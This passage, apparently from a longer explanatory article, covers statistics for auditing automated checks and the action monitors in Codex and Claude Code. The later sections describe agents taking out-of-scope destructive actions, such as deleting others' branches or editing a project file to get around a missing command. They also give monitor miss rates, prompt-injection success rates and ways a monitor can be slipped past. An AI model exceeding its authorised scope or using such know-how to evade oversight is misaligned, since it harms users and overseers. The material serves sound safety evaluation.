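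The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a more cautious arrangement in breast screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, examinations scoring 1–9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more.

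*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines the two reports. False alarms are recalls minus cancers.

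| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

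Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms.

Interval cancers matter because finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. If the extra cancers had all been of this kind, interval cancers would not have fallen. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but did not show that the AI reduced interval cancers.

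The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a machine's score can safely direct human attention, but a radiologist still read every examination, so the trial does not show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring ones. The AI group also differed from the control group in both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

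Other screening studies have tested AI in different roles. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone was statistically non-inferior to two radiologists. Larger programmes have since reported similar gains outside randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The share of women recalled was similar.

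### Why assistance did not help radiologists

The radiologists in MASAI saw the software's output on the most suspicious examinations. A separate experiment shows that such assistance does not always help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess old chest X-rays. The radiologists always saw the image, and for some X-rays they also saw an AI model's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, so the results measure agreement with experts rather than patients' health. Two of the researchers also wrote *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, discussed earlier.

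The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its prediction with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions closed about 18% of the usual gap between their own estimates and the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

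On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' assessments when they indicated with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worsened them when the predictions were uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

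$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \,\log(\text{AI's evidence}) + d\,\log(\text{radiologist's own odds}).$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal reader would set both weights, $b$ and $d$, to 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what the reader already knows. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray, which is the correlation neglect described earlier.

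Underweighting the AI makes it less useful but cannot make decisions worse, because the reader still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can lead to worse decisions. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray leads the AI to put the chance at 40%. A radiologist who has seen the same shadow and knows the patient's history puts it at 20%. If the AI's estimate rests only on the shadow, the radiologist should stay at 20%. A radiologist who treats the two judgements as independent will go up to 60%, or to 38% when giving the AI half the weight an independent judgement deserves. Either increase could lead to an unnecessary follow-up.

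This is why assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist can work better than showing the radiologist the AI's answer. The researchers calculated that, for the radiologists in the experiment, most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If training could correct the radiologists' mistakes, many more cases should go to radiologists who do see it. With ideal readers, every case that needs a person should go to someone who sees the prediction, because extra information never hurts an ideal reader.

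The AI in this experiment was a 2019 model that gave probabilities without marking anything on the image. Assistance that directs a reader to something specific, as the marks in MASAI did, may work differently.

### Choosing the reviewer

In the bail study, whether human review helped or did harm depended on the judge. On average, the worse group of judges had misconduct rates 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and the better group had rates 1.5 points below. If the court had looked only at the average judge, it would have concluded that every override should stop. That would have improved most judges' results but removed the useful overrides of the best 10%.

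Differences between reviewers can also change which cases are worth reviewing. In the earlier example with three groups of items, the automated check was right on 55% of group X and the reviewers on 50%, so the team left group X to the check. Suppose two of the team's ten reviewers are right on 70% of these items and the other eight on 45%, which still averages 50%. If the two better reviewers handle 500 items from group X, they add 75 correct answers, more than the 60 that average reviewers would add in group Y.

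Finding those two people takes a lot of data. The judges had about 600 cases each on average, and Angelova and colleagues still found most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. Reliably detecting even a difference as large as 90% against 80% accuracy takes around 200 cases with known answers per reviewer. A ranking based on 30 cases per reviewer will mostly reflect luck. Judging by the bail study, job titles and years of service are poor substitutes for this data.

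It may also be hard to predict which reviewers AI assistance will help. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of the radiology data in which neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted how AI assistance affected them.

### Knowledge the machine lacks

In these studies, people's most consistent advantage was information that the machine did not have. The better judges used details missing from the risk score, social workers knew the allegation, and radiologists improved when they saw the clinical history. This fits the meta-analysis finding that human–AI teams gain more often when people are the stronger partner. Mammography may be an exception, since the radiologists and the software worked from the same images but may have noticed different things.

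The worse judges had the same reports as the better ones but became less accurate when they departed from the recorded data, so extra information isn't enough. A team should therefore check whether reviewers' reasons for overriding the automated check predict its errors. A reviewer monitoring an agent might know that a database is a disposable test copy, or that a colleague requested an unusual transfer by phone. Either could be a good reason to approve an action that looks dangerous in the log, and is probably a better one than "This agent is usually fine."

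The advantage reviewers get from private information may be temporary, because some of that information could be added to the automated check. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the details that the better judges use. A safety team could similarly ask reviewers to record what they knew whenever they overrule the check, then add the useful facts to its input. This would improve the check and leave less reason to send those cases to people. The child protection agency did the opposite, keeping the algorithm's inputs narrow partly to remind workers that their own judgement mattered. This may be worthwhile where a person must make the final decision anyway, but it prevents the algorithm from learning from the missing information.

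### Limits for safety review

Missing outcomes are an even worse problem for safety teams than for courts. A court doesn't learn what a detained defendant would have done, but it usually finds out if a released defendant misses a hearing or is rearrested. A safety team doesn't learn whether a blocked action would have done harm, and it may not learn whether an approved action did, especially if the agent is concealing the harm. Extrapolating to a 100% approval rate, as the bail researchers did, would not recover harms that nobody discovers.

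The rarity of missed cases is another obstacle. MASAI compared interval cancer rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 among more than 100,000 women, and the result was still too imprecise to show a reduction. In the opening section's invented example, the check misses one harmful action in a day of 10,000 actions. At that rate, a safety trial would need about 930,000 actions in each group to contain as many missed cases as MASAI's control group had interval cancers, and investigators would have to determine whether each action was harmful.

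The systems under review also change much faster than defendants or tumours. The MASAI trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, using version 1.7.0 of its software, and its final results were published in January 2026. If a developer updates a coding agent every month, the results of a trial that long would describe an agent no longer in use. An update can change the kinds of errors as well as their number, so reviewers who were good at catching the old agent's mistakes may have no advantage with the new one. An attacker, or an agent trained against a monitor, may also find out which actions people rarely check, a problem that doesn't arise with tumours.

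A safety team can still copy parts of these designs on a shorter timescale. It can give reviewers some randomly chosen cases, as suggested earlier. It can also randomly vary whether reviewers see the monitor's score, as the child protection trial did, and compare results within the same version of the agent. With only a month's data, this comparison could detect a large effect on common errors but would provide very little evidence about rare, serious ones.

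## Using random samples to find what the router misses

If a router never sends a certain kind of case to a reviewer, the team won't find out how often the automated check is wrong on those cases. Retraining the router on the reviewed cases doesn't help, because they include none of that kind.

This is the *selective labels* problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that an algorithm with no data on true outcomes for a group can only extrapolate from other groups. That extrapolation may be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the medical version, verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, estimates of the initial diagnosis's accuracy based only on tested patients will be biased.

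A team can sometimes reweight its reviewed cases to resemble the unreviewed ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this fails when the choice of which cases to review also depended on something unrecorded, such as a colleague's warning. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of case that no one has reviewed.

Suppose a team stops reviewing a kind of case once the check gets the first ten right. A check that is right only 80% of the time will pass this test about 11% of the time, and the team will then see no evidence that stopping was a mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems that had to learn a language model's accuracy at each confidence level but received the right answer only for questions they sent to an expert. One system relied on its running averages. In 100 runs on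 one set of maths problems, its loss exceeded the ideal policy's by between 11 and 10,658, and the runs that sent fewer questions to the expert generally did worse.

A second system used a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy until it had enough reviews, which cut the average extra cost on those problems from about 1,141 to 299. But the method assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once it stops sending a kind of question to reviewers, it can't detect a later decline in accuracy on those questions. Part of the review budget must therefore go to an *audit sample*, items chosen at random with known probabilities, including some that the check passed with confidence.

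### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the check passed 100,000 items last month, and reviewers read a random 300 of them and found no errors. If a share $p$ of the passed items were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, so up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 items could still be wrong. For a sample of $n$ items with no errors, the bound is about $3/n$. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

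| Errors to rule out among 100,000 passed items | Error rate | Clean reviews needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 or more | 1% | about 300 |
| 100 or more | 0.1% | about 2,950 |
| 10 or more | 0.01% | about 25,900 |
| Any at all | 0.001% | 95,000 |

In the opening section's hypothetical day of 10,000 actions, the check caught 9 of 10 harmful actions and passed 9,891 actions, one of them harmful. A random sample of 300 passed actions would have only a 3% chance of including the harmful one. If the sample contained no harmful actions, up to 97 of the passed actions could still be harmful, so the team could claim only that the check catches at least 9 in 106 harmful actions, or about 8%, even though it actually caught 90%.

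*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves bounds of this kind. It requires the team to fix its audit rule before anyone sees the labels, because a team that kept drawing samples until one came out clean would have shown nothing. It also assumes auditors make no mistakes.

Uniform sampling is a poor way to find very rare harms. If 10 of the 100,000 items are harmful, a random 300 will contain 0.03 of them on average. Suppose 8 of the 10 are among 1,000 items that some other signal, such as access to a password file, marks as suspicious. A random 300 of those would contain 2.4 harmful items on average. But that search wouldn't cover the other 99,000 items, so it can't replace the random sample.

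### Mistakes by the auditors

If reviewers recognise only a share $s$ of the errors they read, a sample in which they find no errors puts an upper bound on $s \times p$ instead of $p$, and the upper bound on $p$ becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. The radiologists who missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare had an $s$ of 0.7, which would raise a 1% bound to 1.4%.

The relevant $s$ is the reviewers' detection rate on errors that the check has missed, which may be much lower than their overall rate. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, it was about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If auditors did no better, finding no errors in a sample of 300 would rule out only error rates above about 20%.

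The team can estimate $s$ with seeded test cases, but the estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the check's real misses. The team can also mix unmarked audit items into the ordinary queue, so that reviewers see faults more often than they would in a purely random sample.

False alarms, by contrast, make the check look worse than it is. If auditors wrongly object to 1% of harmless items, 300 reviews will produce about three apparent errors even when the check has made none. A second, more careful look at each apparent error takes little time because there are so few.

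### Oversampling without bias

A team can audit uncertain items more heavily without distorting the overall estimate if it records each item's chance of selection. Suppose the check was uncertain about 2,000 of the 100,000 passed items. Reviewers read 10% of those and 0.5% of the other 98,000. They find 20 errors among the 200 uncertain items and 1 among the 490 others.

The raw error rate is 21 in 690, or 3%, which is far too high because uncertain items make up so much of the sample. Each error among the uncertain items stands for 10 like it, and the confident one stands for 200. The weighted total is $20 \times 10 + 1 \times 200 = 400$ errors, or 0.4%. In general, if $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the item's chance of selection and $S$ is the sample, the estimate is

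$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An error enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and then counts $1/\pi_i$ times, so on average it counts exactly once. This works only if every item has some chance of selection.

The estimate is unbiased but very imprecise, because half of the estimated 400 errors come from a single item. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of edits to detection rules, is an extreme example of this problem. Its classifier looked for edits that suppressed false positives, and a person checked 15 rejected edits from each of four groups. The largest group had 5,861 edits, so each miss found in its sample would count as about 390 in the estimate. Even if the person found no misses in those 15, the group could still contain more than 1,000. The study reports a separate interval for each group, because a single overall interval would suggest more precision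 than the sample can support.

### Dividing the sample between groups

For a fixed amount of review time, the most precise overall estimate comes from sampling each group $g$ in proportion to

$$n_g \propto \frac{N_g\,\sigma_g}{\sqrt{c_g}},$$

where $N_g$ is the number of items in the group, $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the human and machine verdicts, and $c_g$ is the cost of a review. Larger groups, more variable disagreement and cheaper reviews all call for a bigger sample. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the basic rule in 1934.

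Suppose group A has 8,000 items and the check is wrong on 1% of them, so $\sigma$ is about 0.1. Group B has 2,000 items and the check is wrong on 20%, so $\sigma$ is 0.4. Then $N_g\sigma_g$ is about 800 in both groups, and if reviews take equally long in both, the team should split its sample equally even though A is four times as large. With 300 reviews split equally, the standard error of the overall error rate is 0.92 percentage points, compared with 1.15 if the team samples in proportion to group size. Proportional sampling would need about 470 reviews to match that precision. If a review in B takes four times as long as one in A, the team should take half as many from B as from A.

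The same reasoning shows whether to audit the items a model flagged or those it didn't. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited 650 LinkedIn records labelled by a Qwen model and estimated 21 misses for every false positive. Misses caused about 91% of the resulting bias, so the study recommends auditing unflagged records next. After the researchers added a location-based rule, the ratio fell to about 3 to 1 and misses caused only about half of the bias, which calls for auditing both flagged and unflagged records.

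### Prediction-powered estimation

The formulas so far don't use the machine's scores on unreviewed items. *Prediction-powered estimation* averages the machine's scores over all items, then corrects that average by adding the mean human-minus-machine difference in the sample.

Suppose a monitor's estimated probabilities of harm average 3.0% over all 100,000 items. In a random sample of 400, reviewers judge 5.0% harmful, while the monitor's estimates for the same 400 average 3.5%. The monitor was 1.5 points too low on the sample, and adding that to 3.0% gives an estimate of 4.5% for all the items. The reviewers' figure of 5.0% was probably a little high, since the sample happened to contain items with higher monitor scores than average.

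If some items are more likely to enter the sample, the correction uses the same weights as before. With $f_i$ as the machine's score and $Y_i$ as the human verdict, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{Y_i - f_i}{\pi_i}.$$

On average, the second sum exactly cancels the monitor's errors, so even a very inaccurate monitor makes the result less precise without biasing it. A refinement multiplies the monitor's scores by a number between 0 and 1, fitted to the data, so that a useless monitor has no influence.

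The method helps least when the monitor confidently misses a harmful action. If the monitor scores the action near zero, the human-minus-machine difference is almost 1, as large as it would be with no monitor. If the check gives only yes-or-no verdicts and the sample contains no disagreements, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and the team should use the clean-sample bound instead.

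### How many reviews does an estimate need?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such a study. Let $n^*$ be the number of human reviews the team would need without a machine, $N$ the number of items the machine rates, $\pi$ the share that people also rate, and $R^2$ the share of the variation in human ratings that the machine's ratings predict. The study matches the precision of $n^*$ human reviews when

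$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(1-R^2)\right].$$

If the team would need $n^* = 200$ human reviews without machine ratings and $R^2$ is 0.7, it can instead rate 2,000 items by machine and 65 by hand. If it can do 100 human reviews, 400 machine ratings are enough. However many items the machine rates, the number of human reviews needed never falls below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here. When $R^2$ is 0.1 and $n^*$ is 100, doubling the machine ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews needed by only three.

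Kim also considers two groups of 500 items, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best split needs 94 reviews, 33 from the predictable group and 61 from the other, while a split of 150 and 45 needs 195. That comparison overstates the rule's benefit, because the worse design puts most of its reviews in the predictable group, where they are least useful. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would need just over 100 reviews. In Kim's broader comparison, varying the rate by group saved at most 12.9% of reviews, and barely 2% when the groups were fairly similar.

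The team needs a pilot study to estimate $R^2$, and if the estimate is too high, the team will collect too few reviews. The formula also treats human ratings as correct.

### Learning where to sample

The value of $\sigma_g$ is unknown before labeling begins, so *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) estimates it as labels come in. Each human label improves the estimate for its group and also shows how much the disagreement there varies. The method gives the next label to the group where it should reduce the error most per unit of cost, with a bonus for groups that are still poorly understood.

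On 100 simulated questions, the method matched the accuracy of equal sampling with 18–23% fewer labels. On a real survey of 68 questions, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting each respondent's answers, it needed only 2.5–4.5% fewer labels when 2,000 or more were available. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal sampling was more accurate.

Yes-or-no questions caused most of the problems. A run of identical answers makes a question look easy, so the method switches to other questions while its estimate is still wrong. An audit of rare errors would have the same problem, because a group with no errors in its first 20 reviews has an estimated $\sigma$ of zero. A team with a small budget should probably set a minimum sample for every group and adjust how it allocates the remaining reviews only when the differences between groups are large.

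### Has the system changed, or the check?

Suppose a language-model judge used to approve 95% of an agent's answers and now approves 90%. The agent may have got worse, or the judge's provider may have updated the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases using *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge scores repeatedly. Changes in the agent can't affect these items, so if the judge's scores shift relative to the human labels, the judge has changed.

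Li's main tests used 200 anchors, and the judge re-scored one after every fifth new item. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items or more.

A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores, just as a worse product would. The method correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs on replies and in all 120 on summaries. The product had also got worse in half of these runs, but the method then reports only the judge's change because the judge's other scores are no longer reliable.

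With too few anchors, the method usually gave the wrong diagnosis. One test simulated a change in the judge and used 50 anchors, with one re-scoring every 20 items. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs on replies. It never made this error with the larger set of anchors.

Li also tested the common practice of repeating a standard 5% significance test after every new observation. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance for a fluke. Li's method capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm about the judge at 10%, however often anyone checked the results.

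Anchors take very little review time because people label them only once. The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. But anchors show only whether the judge has changed on familiar items. They don't reveal errors on new kinds of traffic, so they can supplement a random audit but not replace it.

### Correcting cases and measuring the check

Human review can correct individual cases or measure how well the automated check works, and the best cases for each purpose differ. The expected-gain rule sends people the cases where they are likely to improve on the machine. An audit also needs cases that seem almost certainly fine, because the team has to know how often that judgment is wrong.

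An auditor's answer shouldn't replace the automated check's by default. In group Z of the earlier three-group example, auditors who overruled the check would add errors, so a disagreement there should lead to a second review.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two purposes in one rule. People review every item below a confidence threshold and spot-check a small random share of the rest. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, so people review more, while an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the team wants at most 10% of errors to escape review and spot-checks 5% of confident items, an error found in a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found below it, because the spot-check error stands for 20 errors, 19 of which escaped review.

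The researchers tested the rule on language-model responses to dangerous requests. GPT-5.4 supplied the confidence scores, and human labels were treated as the truth. The share of unsafe responses that went unreviewed was close to the target on one dataset. On the other, it slightly exceeded the target for two of the three versions.

People had judged 30% of the responses unsafe in one dataset and 21% in the other, far higher rates than in most monitoring. The guarantee is much weaker when errors are rare. With 5% spot checks, its margin is at least 20 divided by the total number of errors, or 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 errors and 20 points after 100. The rule also assumes that reviewers are always right.

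A team deciding how to split its reviews between auditing and correction can start with the error rate that would make it change its policy. If that rate is 1% of passed items, the team needs about 300 random audit reviews that find no errors, or more if reviewers miss errors, and it can use the rest of its reviews for correction. The audit can be spread over several weeks. If the team does 100 random reviews a week and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3% after one week, 1% after three and 0.6% after five. An update to the agent or the check restarts the count, so the team should audit more heavily just after an update.

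Suppose the 10,000 items in the three-group example arrive every week. The team was using all 500 of its weekly reviews on group Y and gaining 60 correct answers. Moving 100 of those reviews to a random audit lowers the gain to 48. Suppose also that group Z contains 200 items of one type on which the check is confident but right only 40% of the time, while reviewers are right 85% of the time. Five weeks of audits would include about 10 of these items and 6 of the check's errors on them, which may be enough for someone to see a pattern. The team could then review all 200 each week, along with 200 from Y, and gain 114 correct answers while still auditing 100 items. It would have given up 60 correct answers over the five weeks of audits, and would make up that loss in a little over a week.

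If the hidden type had only 2 items a week, five weeks of audits would probably include none. For harms that rare, most of the budget should go to targeted searches and better monitors, with a small random sample to catch larger, unexpected failures.

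## Triage policies at AI developers and online platforms

If a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), the agent could delete branches on the user's own machine or on a server that colleagues share. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. A triage policy sets which actions software allows, refuses or sends to a person, so it determines whether a person sees such a deletion before it happens.

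### Auto-review in Codex

Codex can read the repository without approval. Deleting branches on a remote server requires network access, which the sandbox blocks by default, so Codex has to request approval. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* lists the other requests that trigger a review, such as edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Requests to control a desktop application still go straight to the user.

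The second agent reviews these requests using the user's messages, the commands so far and their results, but it does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning. Under OpenAI's policy, it should refuse actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, or destroying data irreversibly. It also considers what the user asked for, so it may approve deleting branches that the user named but refuse the same command after a vague request.

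After a denial, Codex must find a safer way to proceed or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can deny it again.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the automated check denied seven. Three of those denials reached a person, and no other actions did. People can therefore correct some of the check's false alarms but not its wrong approvals.

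Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. It therefore rarely interrupts work users would allow, but its approvals were not necessarily safe, since some users approved commands they did not understand.

Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic cases of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, compared with the earlier figure of 90.3% for overeager behaviour. The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block. On a harder set of whole sessions, Auto-review caught 96.1%, but a session counted as caught if Auto-review rejected any action in it.

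OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. The company's testers found ways to mislead it, and it cannot monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say that a model hiding its intentions would require other kinds of monitoring.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a three-tier policy for checking actions. Claude Code can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because version control lets the user undo the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Users can exempt specific commands, but auto mode ignores very broad exemptions, such as one for every Python command.

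The branch deletion would go to the classifier. Anthropic gives the deletion as an example of what auto mode should block, because the request is vague, the action is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case and decides. On 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, adding the second stage cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real overeager actions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

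Human review could help when the first stage flags an action and the second clears it. Auto mode lets these actions go ahead without asking anyone. They made up about 60% of the missed harmful actions but only about 8% of ordinary actions, so a reviewer who sampled them should find missed harm several times as often as one who sampled all approvals.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history.

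When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, called *hard denies*, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

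With a 0.4% false-block rate, the classifier would almost never block three harmless actions in a row by chance, so the fallback mostly catches agents that keep trying something risky. The fallback offers less protection against misses. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its verdicts are independent, an agent that attempts three has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

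At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode where it is available. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though the testers in its experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. This advice makes sense if people read more carefully when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

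### Harm in flagged sessions

The earlier comparison found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic used data from May and June 2026 and included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious at 7 or above, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database.

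Because users chose their own mode, perhaps preferring manual approval for delicate systems, the comparison does not show that auto mode prevented harm.

The two percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Auto mode sessions might attract more minor flags because they run longer. Anthropic's post gives no session counts, so readers cannot work out the margin of error. A stronger test would assign the mode at random and count serious harm in all sessions.

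Comparisons between companies can mislead too. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt-injection attempts without either company's check succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the checks on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the agents rather than the checks. Auto-review cut Sol's rate by about 70%, while auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent.

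### Deliberately ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on requests with unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The agent finds several similar items, some of which belong to other people or are still in use, and an answer key lists the ones it may change. The tests used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and the results describe auto mode as of April 2026.

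Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 out-of-scope actions (81.0%). Of these, 51 were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. Version control is a weak safeguard if such a file controls a live system, because an edit can take effect before anyone reverses it.

The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 out-of-scope actions that it did check (70.3%), and it blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%). In the branch tasks, it allowed 17 of 22 out-of-scope actions, even though Anthropic gives branch deletion as an example of what it should block.

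Ji and colleagues stress that these rates do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their benchmark is designed to test the boundary of what a user has authorised. It therefore provides little evidence of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. A language model judged the actions, and its judgements matched human ones on 44 of the 50 actions checked.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and reran the checks on the same recorded actions.

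| Product and version | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Approved, with limits stated | Blocked, with limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code 2.1.311 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex 0.164.0 | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checks barely distinguished between the two kinds of action. Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones. The verdicts also changed when the researchers repeated the test. On the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's check made 13 errors during the tasks, then 10 and 16 in the repeats.

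Missing information caused most of the errors. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. One request, for instance, asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but did not say that only the user's own files counted. A stronger model did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the smaller default model approved 77 in the same test.

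Users know which files they meant, information that the check lacks. They may be able to specify them once, at the start, instead of approving each command. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. However, the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and users' own statements would probably be less complete. The researchers also did not measure how often an agent would need to ask for clarification.

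Some of Codex's remaining errors reflect its policy. Its check, Auto-review, rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. OpenAI built Auto-review to stop serious harm, so the company may have intended these approvals. An organisation that needs agents to respect ownership even when little is at stake would need a stricter rule.

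### Code comments and model audits

OpenAI also uses software to review finished code changes. The reviewer could report every possible bug, but programmers would soon stop reading its comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of showing a finding to a programmer as

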